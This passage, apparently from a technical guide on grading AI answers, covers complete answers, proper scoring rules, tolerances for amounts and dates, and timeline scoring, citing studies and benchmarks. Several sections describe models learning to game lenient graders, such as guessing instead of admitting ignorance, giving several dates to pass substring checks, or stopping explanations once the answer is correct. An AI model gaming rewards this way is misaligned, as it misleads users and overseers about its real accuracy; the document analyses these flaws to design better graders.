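| Offers only the best substitute for the purpose | 33% | 6% | 54% |
| Lists everything available | 3% | 42% | 0% |
| Offers nothing | 8% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the remaining replies offered some other selection. When the prompt explained how to choose a substitute but included no sample reply, GPT-3 still listed everything 39% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the researchers had disabled copying and pasting, which made a long list more work for people than for a model. GPT-3 is also several generations old, so these percentages don't show how current models behave.

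Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2025), in *Relevant answers to polar questions*, explain the human pattern with a mathematical model that builds on ideas like van Rooy's and Benz's. In the model, the answerer infers the asker's likely decision from the question they chose. Someone who wanted Chardonnay would have asked for it, so a question about iced tea suggests that the asker wants iced tea or something close to it. The answerer then scores each possible reply mainly on how useful it would be and slightly on how informative it is, with a penalty for each item mentioned.

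Linglib, a code library that formalises work in linguistics, contains a simplified numerical version of the model. On a ten-point scale, a bare "no" is worth about 3.4 to the asker, the offer of iced coffee 5.6 and the full list 7.1. The list is worth most because the bartender may have misjudged what the customer wants. The model multiplies each value by 0.96 and subtracts 0.96 for each item mentioned, which leaves about 3.3 for "no", 4.4 for the iced coffee and 4.0 for the list. Without the subtraction, the list would still score highest. The full model considers many more replies and rates the list far lower. It predicts the closest substitute 62% of the time, a bare "no" 22% and the full list less than 1%.

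As with the list of newspaper shops, a grader that doesn't penalise extra items would favour the full list. Scoring completeness and helpfulness separately would be better. "No" would get full marks for completeness, and adding one well-chosen alternative would raise the helpfulness score a little. "We have iced coffee" should pass both, since any customer would understand that there is no iced tea.

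### When "it depends" is a complete answer

Agha and Warstadt give "If it rains" as an example of a relevant reply to "Should we cancel the picnic?" that rules out neither answer. It leaves open what to do if the day is dry, since there might be another reason to cancel. "Yes if it rains, otherwise no" covers both cases. It still doesn't choose between yes and no by itself, but it reduces the question to whether it is raining, which the asker can check by looking out of the window.

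An "it depends" answer can be considered complete if it gives the conditions for yes and for no, covers every case the asker could realistically face, and uses conditions the asker can check in time to act. A bare "it depends" gives no conditions. If someone asks whether to cancel, "Yes if cancelling would be for the best, otherwise no" covers every case but is useless, because anyone who could check that condition wouldn't have needed to ask.

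The standard also excludes conditions the asker has already settled. Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days with a receipt. "Yes, if you bought it in the last 30 days and have the receipt, otherwise no" is a complete answer to "Can I return this jacket?" But if the customer has said they bought it last week and have the receipt, the complete answer is "yes", and reciting the policy leaves them to apply it to their own case.

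Sometimes people say "it depends" to hide that they don't know. Whether last night's meeting had a quorum is already settled, so "I don't know, but there was one if at least 12 members came" is a more honest answer than "It depends how many members came." An asker who has the attendance list can then work out the answer.

Because the standard covers only realistic cases, a lawyer can usually meet it without listing every exception to a rule. A doctor can't always meet it, because a patient can't check a condition that requires a blood test. The doctor's reply is incomplete until the result comes back, but it may be the best reply anyone could give, and the doctor should name the test and explain what each result would mean. A grader can give such a reply partial credit, as it would for Groenendijk and Stokhof's indirect answers, which also leave the asker with a further question to pursue.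 It shouldn't give credit for "it depends" alone, because training would then make evasive replies more common.

### Scoring a probability

An answerer who leans towards yes without being sure can say "probably" or, more exactly, "70%". Statisticians have long scored such forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the answer turns out to be yes and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it is no.

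A scoring rule is proper if answerers get the best score they can expect by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose the answerer believes that the probability of yes is *p* and reports *q*. The expected Brier score is:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The report affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. An answerer who believes 0.7 can expect to lose 0.21 by saying so, 0.25 by saying 0.5, and 0.30 by claiming to be certain. Without the squaring, the rule would not be proper. The same answerer would lose 0.42 on average by reporting honestly and 0.30 by claiming to be certain, so training on it would teach overconfidence.

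The Brier score also rewards knowledge. Suppose the answer is yes for half of a set of questions. A forecaster who says 50% every time is well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the answer is yes, but the forecasts help no one. That forecaster loses 0.25 on every question, while one who can tell the yeses from the noes loses less.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

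Most tests of language models don't ask for a probability. They give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that admitting ignorance is never the best strategy under such a scheme, because some answer has at least a small chance of being right and "I don't know" has none. The incentive to guess is particularly strong for yes/no questions. Someone with no idea of the answer can expect half marks by tossing a coin, whereas a guess at a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 tries.

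Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to score replies out of ten, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

They propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a correct answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points and "I don't know" scores 0, then answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). The table gives the expected score for answering.

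| Chance of being right | No penalty | Lose 1 point | Lose 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Yes/no questions need a larger penalty for wrong answers than other questions do. One of the two answers always has a probability of at least 50%, so with a penalty of 1 point, a model never does better by abstaining. With a penalty of 3 points, abstaining is better when the likelier answer has a probability below 75%.

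Kalai, Nachum and colleagues later measured the effect of the scoring rule on 4,326 short factual questions, most of which would be harder to guess than a yes or no (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy alone. If each error loses a point, o4-mini scores −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

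They also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with the penalty stated in each question. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four still had negative scores, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

### Training with a reward for calibration

Developers can put a proper scoring rule into the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and its confidence in that answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. At 70% confidence, a correct answer earns 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 and a wrong one earns 0 − 0.49 = −0.49.

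A policy gains nothing by giving obviously wrong answers with zero confidence, even though these have a perfect Brier score. An honest answer with probability *p* of being correct has an expected reward of *p*², so the most likely answer is always the best one to give. This doesn't hold for every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score penalizes an answer by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If it replaced the Brier score here, an honest "yes" at 50% would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, and a policy could do better by answering "purple" with zero confidence, for a reward of 0.

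Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required it to combine information from several passages. They removed some of these passages so that the model often lacked information it needed. After ordinary right-or-wrong training, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual success rate was 0.37. With the combined reward, the gap was 0.03 and accuracy was almost the same (62.1%, compared with 63.0% after right-or-wrong training). On six other sets of questions, right-or-wrong training widened the gap from 0.40 to 0.46, while the combined reward narrowed it to 0.21, which is still a large error for someone deciding whether to act on a "yes".

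## Questions about amounts

The question "How much did the company cut its emissions between 2020 and 2025?" has a different answer for each possible cut, and the asker's purpose determines which differences matter. A complete answer about an amount needs several pieces of information, whereas one word can completely answer a yes/no question. A reply can get most of those pieces right and still leave the question unanswered.

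### Six slots

A question writer can treat the answer as a form with six fields. The table lists each field with its value from reply B, which gave the cut as 18%, from 50,000 to 41,000 tonnes.

| Slot | In reply B | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 18 (or 9,000) | No answer |
| Unit | Per cent (or tonnes) | No answer, since "by 18" could mean either |
| Quantity | The company's total yearly emissions | The number may answer a different question |
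| Baseline and period | 2020 to 2025 | None, if the reply keeps to the question's dates |
| Precision | About the nearest percentage point | A coarser answer, such as "nearly a fifth" |
| Uncertainty | Not stated | A complete answer, but the asker can't tell how far to trust it |

A reply can leave out details that the question already gives. If someone asks by what percentage a company's total emissions fell between two dates, "18%" is a complete reply. But a reply that changes one of these details without saying so answers a different question, even if its value and unit look right. Suppose the reply is that emissions *per product* fell by 18%. If the company also made 25% more products, its total emissions rose by 2.5%, because 1.25 × 0.82 = 1.025.

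"18%" and "9,000 tonnes" both directly answer "how much?", but the asker can't work out one from the other without knowing the 2020 total. Reply B serves both an investor who needs the percentage to compare companies of different sizes and an official who needs the tonnes to add up a country's emissions.

Precision and uncertainty need separate slots because they vary independently. "18.3%" may be a guess, and "between 10% and 30%" may be certain.

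### The most informative true amount

Linguists call questions with "how much", "how many" or "how high" degree questions. More than one amount can be true, so linguists have to explain which one is the answer. If John read exactly five books, it is also strictly true that he read four, but someone who asks "How many books did John read?" wants to hear "five". The linguist Hotze Rullmann first proposed that degree questions ask for the maximum. That fails for "How many eggs are sufficient to bake this cake?" If three eggs are enough, so are four, five and six, so there is no maximum, and the cook wants to know the minimum.

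Beck and Rullmann (1996), in *Degree Questions, Maximal Informativeness, and Exhaustivity*, replaced both rules with a single rule that the complete answer is the most informative true answer. They start from Karttunen's set of true answers and join all its members with "and". If *Q*(*w*) is the set of true answers in situation *w*, the complete answer is their intersection, ∩*Q*(*w*), which holds only in situations where every member is true. The result depends on what one true amount implies about the others.

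| Question | What one true amount implies | Complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| "How many books did John read?" | Every smaller number is true too | The largest: five |
| "How many eggs are sufficient?" | Every larger number is true too | The smallest: three |
| "With how many people can you play this game?" | Nothing about other numbers | The whole list: four, five or six |

The game shows why neither a maximum nor a minimum would work as a general rule. Some games need an even number of players, and a university might let students take either four courses or between six and eight.

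As with the dinner guests, the joined answer, "John read five books", is strongly exhaustive only if we add "and no more". Fox (2018), in *Partition by exhaustification*, later argued that strengthening each possible answer in roughly this way must always produce a partition. It does for the books, since nobody can have read both exactly four and exactly five.

The grading rule should depend on the kind of degree question. Suppose a cake needs at least three eggs. A rule that accepts any number within one of the reference answer would accept both "two", which is too few to make the cake, and "four", which only wastes an egg. When a question asks for a minimum, the rule should be stricter about answers that are too low.

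Beck and Rullmann also found a kind of degree question that their rule gets wrong. If 86 people were at a party, the most informative true answer to "How many people were there at most?" is "at most 86". But they observe that someone who knows there were no more than 90 already knows how many were there at most. They conclude that such questions accept mention-some answers, so any reasonable bound is an acceptable answer. "How tall can a polar bear be?" can also accept a mention-some answer when the asker is a sculptor making a realistic life-size bear.

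### What a round number conveys

A road sign near Zurich airport warns drivers of a stop sign 103 metres ahead. Visitors find it absurdly precise, though nobody would notice one that said 100 metres. In *Approximate interpretation of number words*, Krifka (2007) explains the difference by what a listener can infer from the speaker's choice of words.

Suppose the number could be anything from 1 to 100, and the listener doesn't know whether the speaker means it exactly or approximately. A speaker who meant "thirty-eight" approximately could have said "forty", which is shorter and conveys much the same thing, so "thirty-eight" must be exact. "Forty" could be either, but the approximate reading covers more numbers. Krifka gives that reading a probability of 0.08, compared with 0.01 for exactly 40. The listener therefore takes "forty" as approximate without needing a general preference for vagueness.

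Word length is only part of the explanation, because "forty-five minutes" is longer than "forty minutes" but sounds more approximate. Krifka argues that people measure on scales of different coarseness. Forty-five is a point on the scale of quarter hours, where it stands for anything from 38 to 52 minutes, while forty appears only on a finer scale. "Twenty-four hours" is likewise looser than "twenty-three hours".

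A grader that ignores how people use round numbers will mark good answers wrong. Cummins (2019) notes in *Some contexts requiring precise number meanings* that people can judge "100 people attended" true when 98 or 102 did. In an earlier paper, Krifka took "one thousand kilometres", given as the distance from Amsterdam to Vienna, to be accurate to within 50 km, and called it pedantic to correct someone more precisely than they had chosen to speak. But context can require exactness. Someone who offers a car for a thousand euros won't take 980, and "forty" is a wrong answer to "What is 13 plus 26?"

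Reply B's figures also look rounded, which makes its percentage less certain. If both tonnages are correct to the nearest thousand, the 2020 figure lies between 49,500 and 50,500 and the 2025 figure between 40,500 and 41,500. The true cut could then be anywhere from about 16% to 20%. "18%" is a fair summary, but "18.0%" would be more precise than the data support.

Rounding is a poor way to express uncertainty. Lewis (2023) points out in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* that people don't always mean round numbers as approximations. A cut of "20%" might be a guess or a careful measurement that happened to come out round. "About 20%, give or take 5 points" makes the uncertainty explicit.

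### When a bound or a word is enough

On van Rooy's account, a reply is complete when it settles the asker's decision, so a bound can be as complete as an exact figure. Suppose a manager gets a bonus if the company cut its emissions by at least 15%. "At least 16%" settles whether to pay the bonus, even though it doesn't give the exact cut. "More than a tenth" doesn't settle it, because the cut could be 12% or 18%.

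An amount given in words, such as "none", "half" or "all of it", can also be enough to settle a decision. If the asker is choosing which source of emissions to cut first, "too little to matter" could completely answer "How much do our flights add to the company's emissions?" But that answer relies on the answerer's idea of what matters. "Under 1%, so too little to matter" is slightly longer and lets the asker disagree. An auditor who has to report every source would still need the figure.

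A grader can accept such answers only if the question writer has recorded the purpose and the threshold. The grader should also check the claim against the facts. Otherwise a policy can be rewarded for answering "too little to matter" every time, without working out the amount. "Significantly" shouldn't pass at all, because it has no agreed lower limit and would fit almost any cut.

### Accuracy against informativeness

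Someone unsure of an amount can give a narrow range that may be wrong or a wide one that may be useless. In three studies reported in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) asked people to rank estimates. The rankings fitted a model in which people add a value for accuracy to a value for informativeness, so more of one can make up for less of the other.

One question was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. The participants learned that the answer was 159 and then chose between two estimates, "140–150" and "50–300". Only the second contains 159, but 90% preferred the first, according to Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*. The two researchers measure error relative to the precision that an estimate claims:

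normalised error = (truth − midpoint of the range) ÷ width of the range

"120–140" misses 159 by about 1.5 times its own width and "130–132" by 14 times, although their midpoints are almost the same.

In their 1997 paper, about 130 people in three groups gave estimates in answer to 42 general-knowledge questions. The first group answered as if a friend had asked, choosing how coarse a scale to use, such as decades or centuries. The second gave ranges that they were 95% sure contained the truth. The third gave a best guess, plus or minus an error. The three groups' ranges contained the truth 55%, 43% and 45% of the time, respectively. The second group's ranges were not significantly wider than the others', and the median participant in that group would have had to make them 17 times as wide to be right 95% of the time.

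The widths were still informative, because people gave wider ranges where their errors were larger, with an average correlation between 0.71 and 0.82. Someone who dates an event to a particular decade is likely to be within about two decades of the truth, even if the decade itself is wrong.

Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little often gave more precise answers than their own confidence supported, even though they could have given coarser ones. The option of saying "don't know" allowed them to avoid this. Psychologists usually call such narrow estimates overconfident. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author reply that people may be guessing sensibly, because they want a guess to be informative as well as likely. That defence is reasonable, but it doesn't help an asker who takes the range literally.

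Yaniv and Foster add that a listener can see at once how informative an estimate is but usually finds out only later whether it was accurate. People who compare two replies without knowing the right answer are in the same position. A reward model trained on their choices may therefore favour narrow ranges more than it should.

### Giving credit for coarser answers

Most tests of language models accept answers at only one level of detail. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) instead gave each question a list of correct answers, ordered from most to least specific. For the question of who wrote *The Golden Gate*, the list runs from "Alistair MacLean" through "a Scottish novelist" to "a novelist". This recognises partial knowledge, but someone still has to decide how much credit each level earns.

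Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, base the credit on how much uncertainty a correct answer removes:

credit = log(initial range ÷ range left open) ÷ log(initial range ÷ finest range)

A wrong answer scores −1 and no answer scores 0. This scoring was designed for dates and places, but it also works for amounts. Suppose the company's cut could be anything up to 100%, and differences smaller than one percentage point don't matter. If correct, "18%" scores 1, "between 10% and 20%" scores log 10 ÷ log 100 = 0.5, and "less than half" scores 0.15. A model that is certain that the cut is between 10% and 20% can score 0.5 by giving that range. If it names a single percentage instead, its expected score is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is its chance of being right, so it should name one only if *p* is above 75%.

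Their results show why accuracy alone is a bad guide to how precise an answer should be. Ministral 3 3B, a small open model, gave correct birth and death dates for well-known people 38% of the time. When the researchers cut every answer down to the year, accuracy rose to 75%, because many of the wrong dates contained the right year. But this also removed correct days and months. They then trained the model to give the most precise answer that at least 16 of its own 20 sampled replies agreed on, or to say "I don't know". Its accuracy was a little lower, at 70%, but its average score was 0.30, compared with 0.15 for the shortened answers and −0.24 before training. The method worked less well for Gemma 4 31B, the largest of the four models tested, which scored 0.16 after training but would have scored 0.30 if its answers had been cut down to the year.

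Both scoring methods depend on identifying which answers are coarser versions of the truth. *Granuscore* (2026) estimates how fine-grained a text is without a reference answer. When Ellinger and Groh compared its estimates with people's judgements of which of two answers was finer, agreement was only fair (0.26, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Counting words did better, at 0.38, and combining the two reached 0.48. Longer answers do tend to be finer, but a grader that relied on length would easily misclassify padded answers as finer.

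### Scoring the number

The simplest rule is exact match, which passes "18" and fails everything else. It suits counts and arithmetic, but for measurements it fails answers like 18.1 that differ from the reference only by rounding. A tolerance fixes this. Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Aryabhata 2*, trained a model for Indian entrance examinations with a rule that accepts a number *a* as a match for the reference answer *b* if:

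|*a* − *b*| ≤ max(0.01 × max(|*a*|, |*b*|), 0.01)

The answer and the true value may differ by 1% of the larger or by 0.01, whichever is more. If the true value is a cut of 18%, this tolerance accepts 18.1 and rejects 18.2. No single tolerance suits every quantity. This one accepts 0.012 when the truth is 0.004, which is three times too high. It also accepts 2000 for 2020, which is a small error for a weight in tonnes but a large one for a date. A rule that compares only the numbers also rejects 0.18 when the true value is written as 18%, although the two are equal.

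If the true cut is 18%, pass-or-fail rules treat answers of 19% and 90% as equally wrong. Relative error, the size of the miss divided by the true value, distinguishes them. It is about 6% for the first and 400% for the second. But relative error is undefined when the true amount is zero, and a policy trained to minimise it would learn to understate, because a guess that is too low can be off by at most 100% while a high guess can be off by any amount. For example, if the true cut is equally likely to be 10% or 40%, guessing 10% gives an average relative error of 37.5%, while guessing the midpoint, 25%, gives about 94%.

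None of these rules rewards an honest statement of uncertainty. The interval score does, by charging for both width and error. The answerer gives a range from *l* to *u* that should contain the truth *x* with probability 1 − *α*, and lower scores are better:

score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × (distance from *x* to the range, if *x* is outside it)

At the 90% level *α* is 0.1, so each point by which the range misses costs 20. If the true cut is 18%:

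| Range | Cost of width | Cost of missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 21 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 to 14 | 4 | 20 × 4 = 80 | 84 |
| 0 to 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Like the Brier score, this rule is proper. Raising the top of the range by one point adds 1 to the penalty, but removes 20 if the truth lies above the new top. This lowers the expected penalty only if the chance of that is more than 1 in 20. The best range therefore leaves a 5% chance that the truth lies above it and a 5% chance that it lies below.

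By this score, the people who preferred "140–150" for the United Nations chose the better range at the 90% level, where its penalty is 10 + 20 × 9 = 190 and the penalty for "50–300" is 250. At the 95% level, each unit of error adds 40, so the penalties are 370 and 250 and the wider range is better. Whoever sets the level decides how heavily to penalize error relative to vagueness, and should do so with the asker's purpose in mind. They also have to put different questions on a common scale before averaging, because the same range for the company's cut would have a penalty of 6 in percentage points and 3,000 in tonnes.

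*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) used this score on estimation questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The models gave ranges for the answer's power of ten. Ranges that should have contained the right answer 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time on average. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained it 63% of the time at the 90% level and 64% at the 99% level. Asking for more confidence made almost no difference, much as it had with Yaniv and Foster's participants. The models were small and are now several generations old.

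A simple correction worked well. The researchers measured how far the true answers fell outside the models' ranges on one set of questions and widened the ranges on new questions accordingly. At the 99% level, this cut GPT-4o-mini's average score from 238 to 109. But the correction adjusts the ranges after the model has given them and doesn't teach the model which of its estimates are weak.

### The right number without an explanation

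Even a reward that judges numbers perfectly can lead to incomplete answers. PhysicsWallah, the company behind Aryabhata 2, teaches online classes, and a student who asks "How much force acts on the block?" also wants to know how to work it out. In early experiments, Rastogi and colleagues rewarded the model only for accuracy, and it often stopped as soon as it had given the correct answer, without enough explanation for a student.

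The designers responded by multiplying the accuracy reward by a format reward, which is itself the product of two scores. One depends on the length of the final answer, not counting the model's preliminary reasoning:

| Length of final answer | Length score |
|---|---|
| Under 100 characters | 0 |
| 100 to 249 | 0.6 |
| 250 to 499 | 0.8 |
| 500 or more | 1 |

The other is highest when the final answer makes up between 30% and 70% of the model's output, which discourages very long reasoning. A correct response with 2,700 characters of reasoning and a 300-character final answer earns 0.8 × 0.33, or about 0.27. With 1,000 characters of each, it earns the full 1.

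The designers multiplied the rewards instead of adding them, so a wrong answer earns nothing, however much explanation comes with it. For the same reason, a correct answer of under 100 characters also earns nothing. That would be a bad rule for someone who only wants the amount.

The trained model averaged 89% on recent entrance examinations, compared with 83% for the model it started from, and used less than half as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Rastogi and colleagues did not measure the quality of the explanations. Their format reward counts characters, so repetitive text receives the same format reward as a physics explanation of the same length. A rubric could check whether the solution names the law it uses, substitutes the values and carries the units through to the result.

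## Questions about dates, durations and sequences

Suppose factory workers strike from Monday 3 March 2025 to Friday 21 March and return to work on Monday 24 March. Four different questions about the strike's timing can all sound like requests for a timeline.

| Question | Answer type | What a complete answer must do |
|---|---|---|
| "When did the strike end?" | A date | Place the event at the grain the asker needs |
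| "How long did it last?" | An amount of time | Give a value and a unit |
| "Which came first, the vote, the talks or the walkout?" | An order | Place each named event before or after each of the others |
| "How did the strike unfold?" | A timeline | Include every event that matters for the asker's purpose, in order, with dates where the asker needs them |

An asker who is given the start and end dates can work out the duration by subtraction. The duration alone doesn't determine either date, and the order of events determines neither dates nor durations. The first three questions also specify which events the answer must cover, whereas "How did the strike unfold?" leaves that choice to the answerer.

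Even the first question needs a more exact definition of the event. The strike ended on 21 March if "ended" means the last day anyone was on strike, and on 24 March if it means the day work resumed. An office calculating lost wages needs to know which of these dates it has been given.

### Tolerances in days

A grader can mark dates and durations with a tolerance, as it can other amounts, by allowing an error of up to *ε* days. It must first put the answer and the true value into the same form. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-T1*, trained small language models to answer questions about long chat histories. Their grader treats "2025-09-24" and "September 24, 2025" as the same date and then requires an exact match. Relative expressions are harder to convert. In one of their examples, someone says on 10 January 2024 that an event happened "last night", so the right answer is 9 January.

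For durations they set *ε* to one day, so 12, 13 and 14 days all pass when the true answer is 13. *LongMemEval* (2024), a test of how well chat assistants remember earlier conversations, has a similar rule. Its instructions tell the judge to accept 19 days when the answer is 18. This is reasonable, because people count days in different ways. From 3 to 21 March is 18 days by subtraction and 19 if both ends count. (The wages office would count 15 working days.)

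*LongMemEval* allows an error of one whether the answer is in days, weeks or months. An error of one day in 18 is about 6%, while answering "three months" when the truth is two is an error of 50%. Even one day can be too much for someone with a court deadline. *LexKairos* (2026) tests models on legal time limits. Its database includes dates known only to the month and times within a day, but the test uses only events dated to the day, so it doesn't measure whether models can combine dates of different precision.

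Some graders are far more lenient. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) compares memory systems for AI agents, partly on questions from LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations. Its judge accepts dates off by up to 14 days, durations off by up to 50%, and any reply that gives at least one correct item from a list. The researchers call these rules permissive and don't claim that the accepted answers are equivalent to the true ones.

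| Grader | Accepted if the truth is 13 days | Accepted if the truth is 21 March | One date when the question requires three |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LongMemEval* | 12 to 14 days | 21 March | Fails |
| Goel and colleagues' LoCoMo judge | 7 to 19 days | 7 March to 4 April | Passes |

The second judge would accept 17 March as the start of the strike and 7 March as its end, so two passing answers could have the strike ending before it began.

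*LongMemEval* accepts a reply that contains all the steps needed to reach the answer, but rejects one that contains only part of the required information. If the question is "How long did it last?", then "It ran from 3 to 21 March" passes and "It began on 3 March" fails. This fits the theory of questions, since only the first reply lets the asker work out the duration. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a test on documents that change over time, is stricter about dates. A wrong date scores zero when the question has one date, and when there are several, a reply gets credit for its meaning only if every date is right.

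### Whether judges apply the rules

*LongMemEval* compared its judge with human experts on 30 replies about time from each of two models. The judge was right on all 30 from one model and 29 from the other. Later checks on other data found more errors. *A-TMA* (2026) had a person and a judge model label 50 replies to LoCoMo questions as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and the two agreed on 72%. Many of the disagreements were about partial credit for relative time expressions. *MemLens* (2026) used fixed rules to re-mark 12,234 items whose answers have a fixed form. The judge had passed wrong answers on 5.4% of items and failed right ones on 1.0%, so its errors mostly raised scores.

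Fixed rules can be lenient too. *CREDO* (Leng, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer questions from a database of dated facts. In both training and testing, a reply passes if an accepted answer appears anywhere in it. If the reference is "21 March", then "It ended on 14 March, 21 March or 28 March" passes, although it doesn't settle on one date. The result also depends on how precise the reference is. If the reference is "March 2025", then "14 March 2025" passes even if the day is wrong, but if the reference is "21 March 2025", the true answer "March 2025" fails. The trained model scored 97.7% on 129 questions whose answers were times. That figure doesn't show whether the model gave one date or several, and nothing in the reward discourages it from giving several.

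Reference answers can be oddly precise. One question in Du and colleagues' data asks when Debra Ryan is working on starting her own business, and the reference answer is "8:35 pm, February 21, 2020". Most people asking that would be satisfied with the month. The prompt tells the model to give times to the second, so the expected format is clear, but the model may learn to give more precise times than ordinary users want.

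### Overlap of intervals

When the answer is a stretch of time, a grader can measure how far the answer and the truth overlap:

overlap = time in both intervals ÷ time in either interval

Suppose an event in a video runs from second 10 to second 20, and a model answers that it runs from second 15 to second 25. The two intervals share 5 seconds (15 to 20) and together cover 15 seconds (10 to 25), so the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33. Both intervals last 10 seconds, so the same answer would get full marks for duration.

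Answers with similar overlap scores can have very different faults. The strike lasted 19 days, counted in whole days. "Some time in March" covers 31 days and includes all 19, so it scores 19/31, or 0.61. "From 3 to 14 March" covers 12 of the 19 and no other days, so it scores 12/19, or 0.63. The first reply is vague but true, while the second would leave the wages office's count of strike days a week short. An answer that misses the interval by a day also scores zero, the same as one that misses it by a year. For an event that happens at a single moment, the distance in days is a better measure.

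### Agreement of order

There are three common ways to score an order. Exact match gives credit only if the whole sequence is right. The second, which Du and colleagues use, measures the share of events in the right position. The third checks whether the reply puts each pair of events in the right order. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 for a reversed sequence to 1 for a perfect one. If there are no ties, (tau + 1)/2 is the share of pairs in the right order.

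With eight events there are 28 pairs, and the methods can disagree about which reply is better:

| Order in the reply | Exact match | Right position | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0 | 0 | 21/28 = 0.75 |
| 8, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 1 | 0 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 15/28 = 0.54 |
| 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first reply misplaces only one event, but this pushes every other event out of position. Under Du and colleagues' reward, the reply would earn −1 for accuracy, the same as the reversed sequence. Counting pairs seems fairer if the asker wants to know what came before what, but position matters more if the question is which event came third.

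Their results show how much the effect of training can vary between kinds of time question. The reward weighted the accuracy of the answer at 0.6, citing the right conversations at 0.2 and citing evidence from the right period at 0.2. They also filtered the chat history before giving it to the trained models. The table gives scores in per cent for two sizes of the model Qwen2.5.

| Question | 3B, original | 3B, trained | 7B, original | 7B, trained |
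|---|---|---|---|---|
| A date | 5.6 | 50.0 | 61.1 | 61.1 |
| A duration | 7.2 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 8.6 |
| The order of a set of events | 12.5 | 12.4 | 16.7 | 27.1 |
| All 11 kinds of question | 49.4 | 66.9 | 53.2 | 67.0 |

The test had only 200 questions, so the scores for each kind of question are rough. Still, the smaller model improved greatly overall but not on durations or order. A random ordering of eight events puts one event, or 12.5%, in the right position on average. If all the order questions had eight events, as the published example does, the smaller model did no better than chance. GPT-4 scored only 54.9% on durations and 35.4% on order even when given the right passages, so finding the evidence is not the only difficulty.

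The pass-or-fail rule may partly explain the poor results on durations. An answer that is off by two days gets the same −1 as one that is off by two years. The researchers sampled eight replies to each question. If those attempts were independent, a model that is right 7% of the time would get all eight wrong on more than half of the questions, and it would learn nothing from the accuracy reward on those questions. A reward that fell gradually with the size of the error would favour the closer answers.

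### Which events belong in a timeline

Du and colleagues call their ordering task "Timeline", but it supplies the events and asks only for their order. A real timeline question requires the answerer to select the events as well. Suppose the reference timeline for the strike is:

- **24 February:** union members vote to strike.
- **3 March:** the workers walk out.
- **10 March:** talks resume.
- **19 March:** the company drops its plan to cut pensions.
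- **21 March:** the two sides sign a deal.

Graders can score the selection of events by precision, the share of the reply's events that are in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's events that are in the reply. They can score dates the same way. A reply that leaves out only the pension decision has a precision of 4/4 and a recall of 4/5 for both events and dates. Its dates and order are correct, but it omits the event that ended the dispute. A reply that leaves out only the resumption of talks gets the same scores.

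A grader could give the pension decision a weight of 6 and each other event a weight of 1. Recall would then be 4/10 for the first reply and 9/10 for the second. But the weights have to depend on the asker's purpose. These weights suit someone who wants to know how the dispute was settled. A lawyer checking whether the union gave enough notice needs the vote and the walkout, and may not care about pensions. The wages office needs the return to work on 24 March, which isn't in the reference. Formulas for precision and recall can't determine which events belong there.

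Goel and colleagues score event-ordering questions from another test, BEAM, by combining recall with order. A judge model lists the events in the reply and matches each one to a reference event. The score is then:

score = share of reference events found × (tau + 1)/2

Both replies about the strike score 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and the pass mark is 0.5. A reply could omit two of the five events, including the decisive one, and still pass with 0.6. The formula also has no term for precision, so adding irrelevant events to a reply does not lower its score.

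### When will it happen?

Nobody can be sure when an ongoing strike will end, so the complete answer to a question such as "When will the strike end?" is a probability distribution over dates. It gives the chance that the event will have happened by each date and the chance that it never will. A single date answers the question directly but leaves out how likely the other dates are. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) likewise defines forecasting as reporting a distribution for something not yet observed, under a rule that fixes what counts as the outcome.

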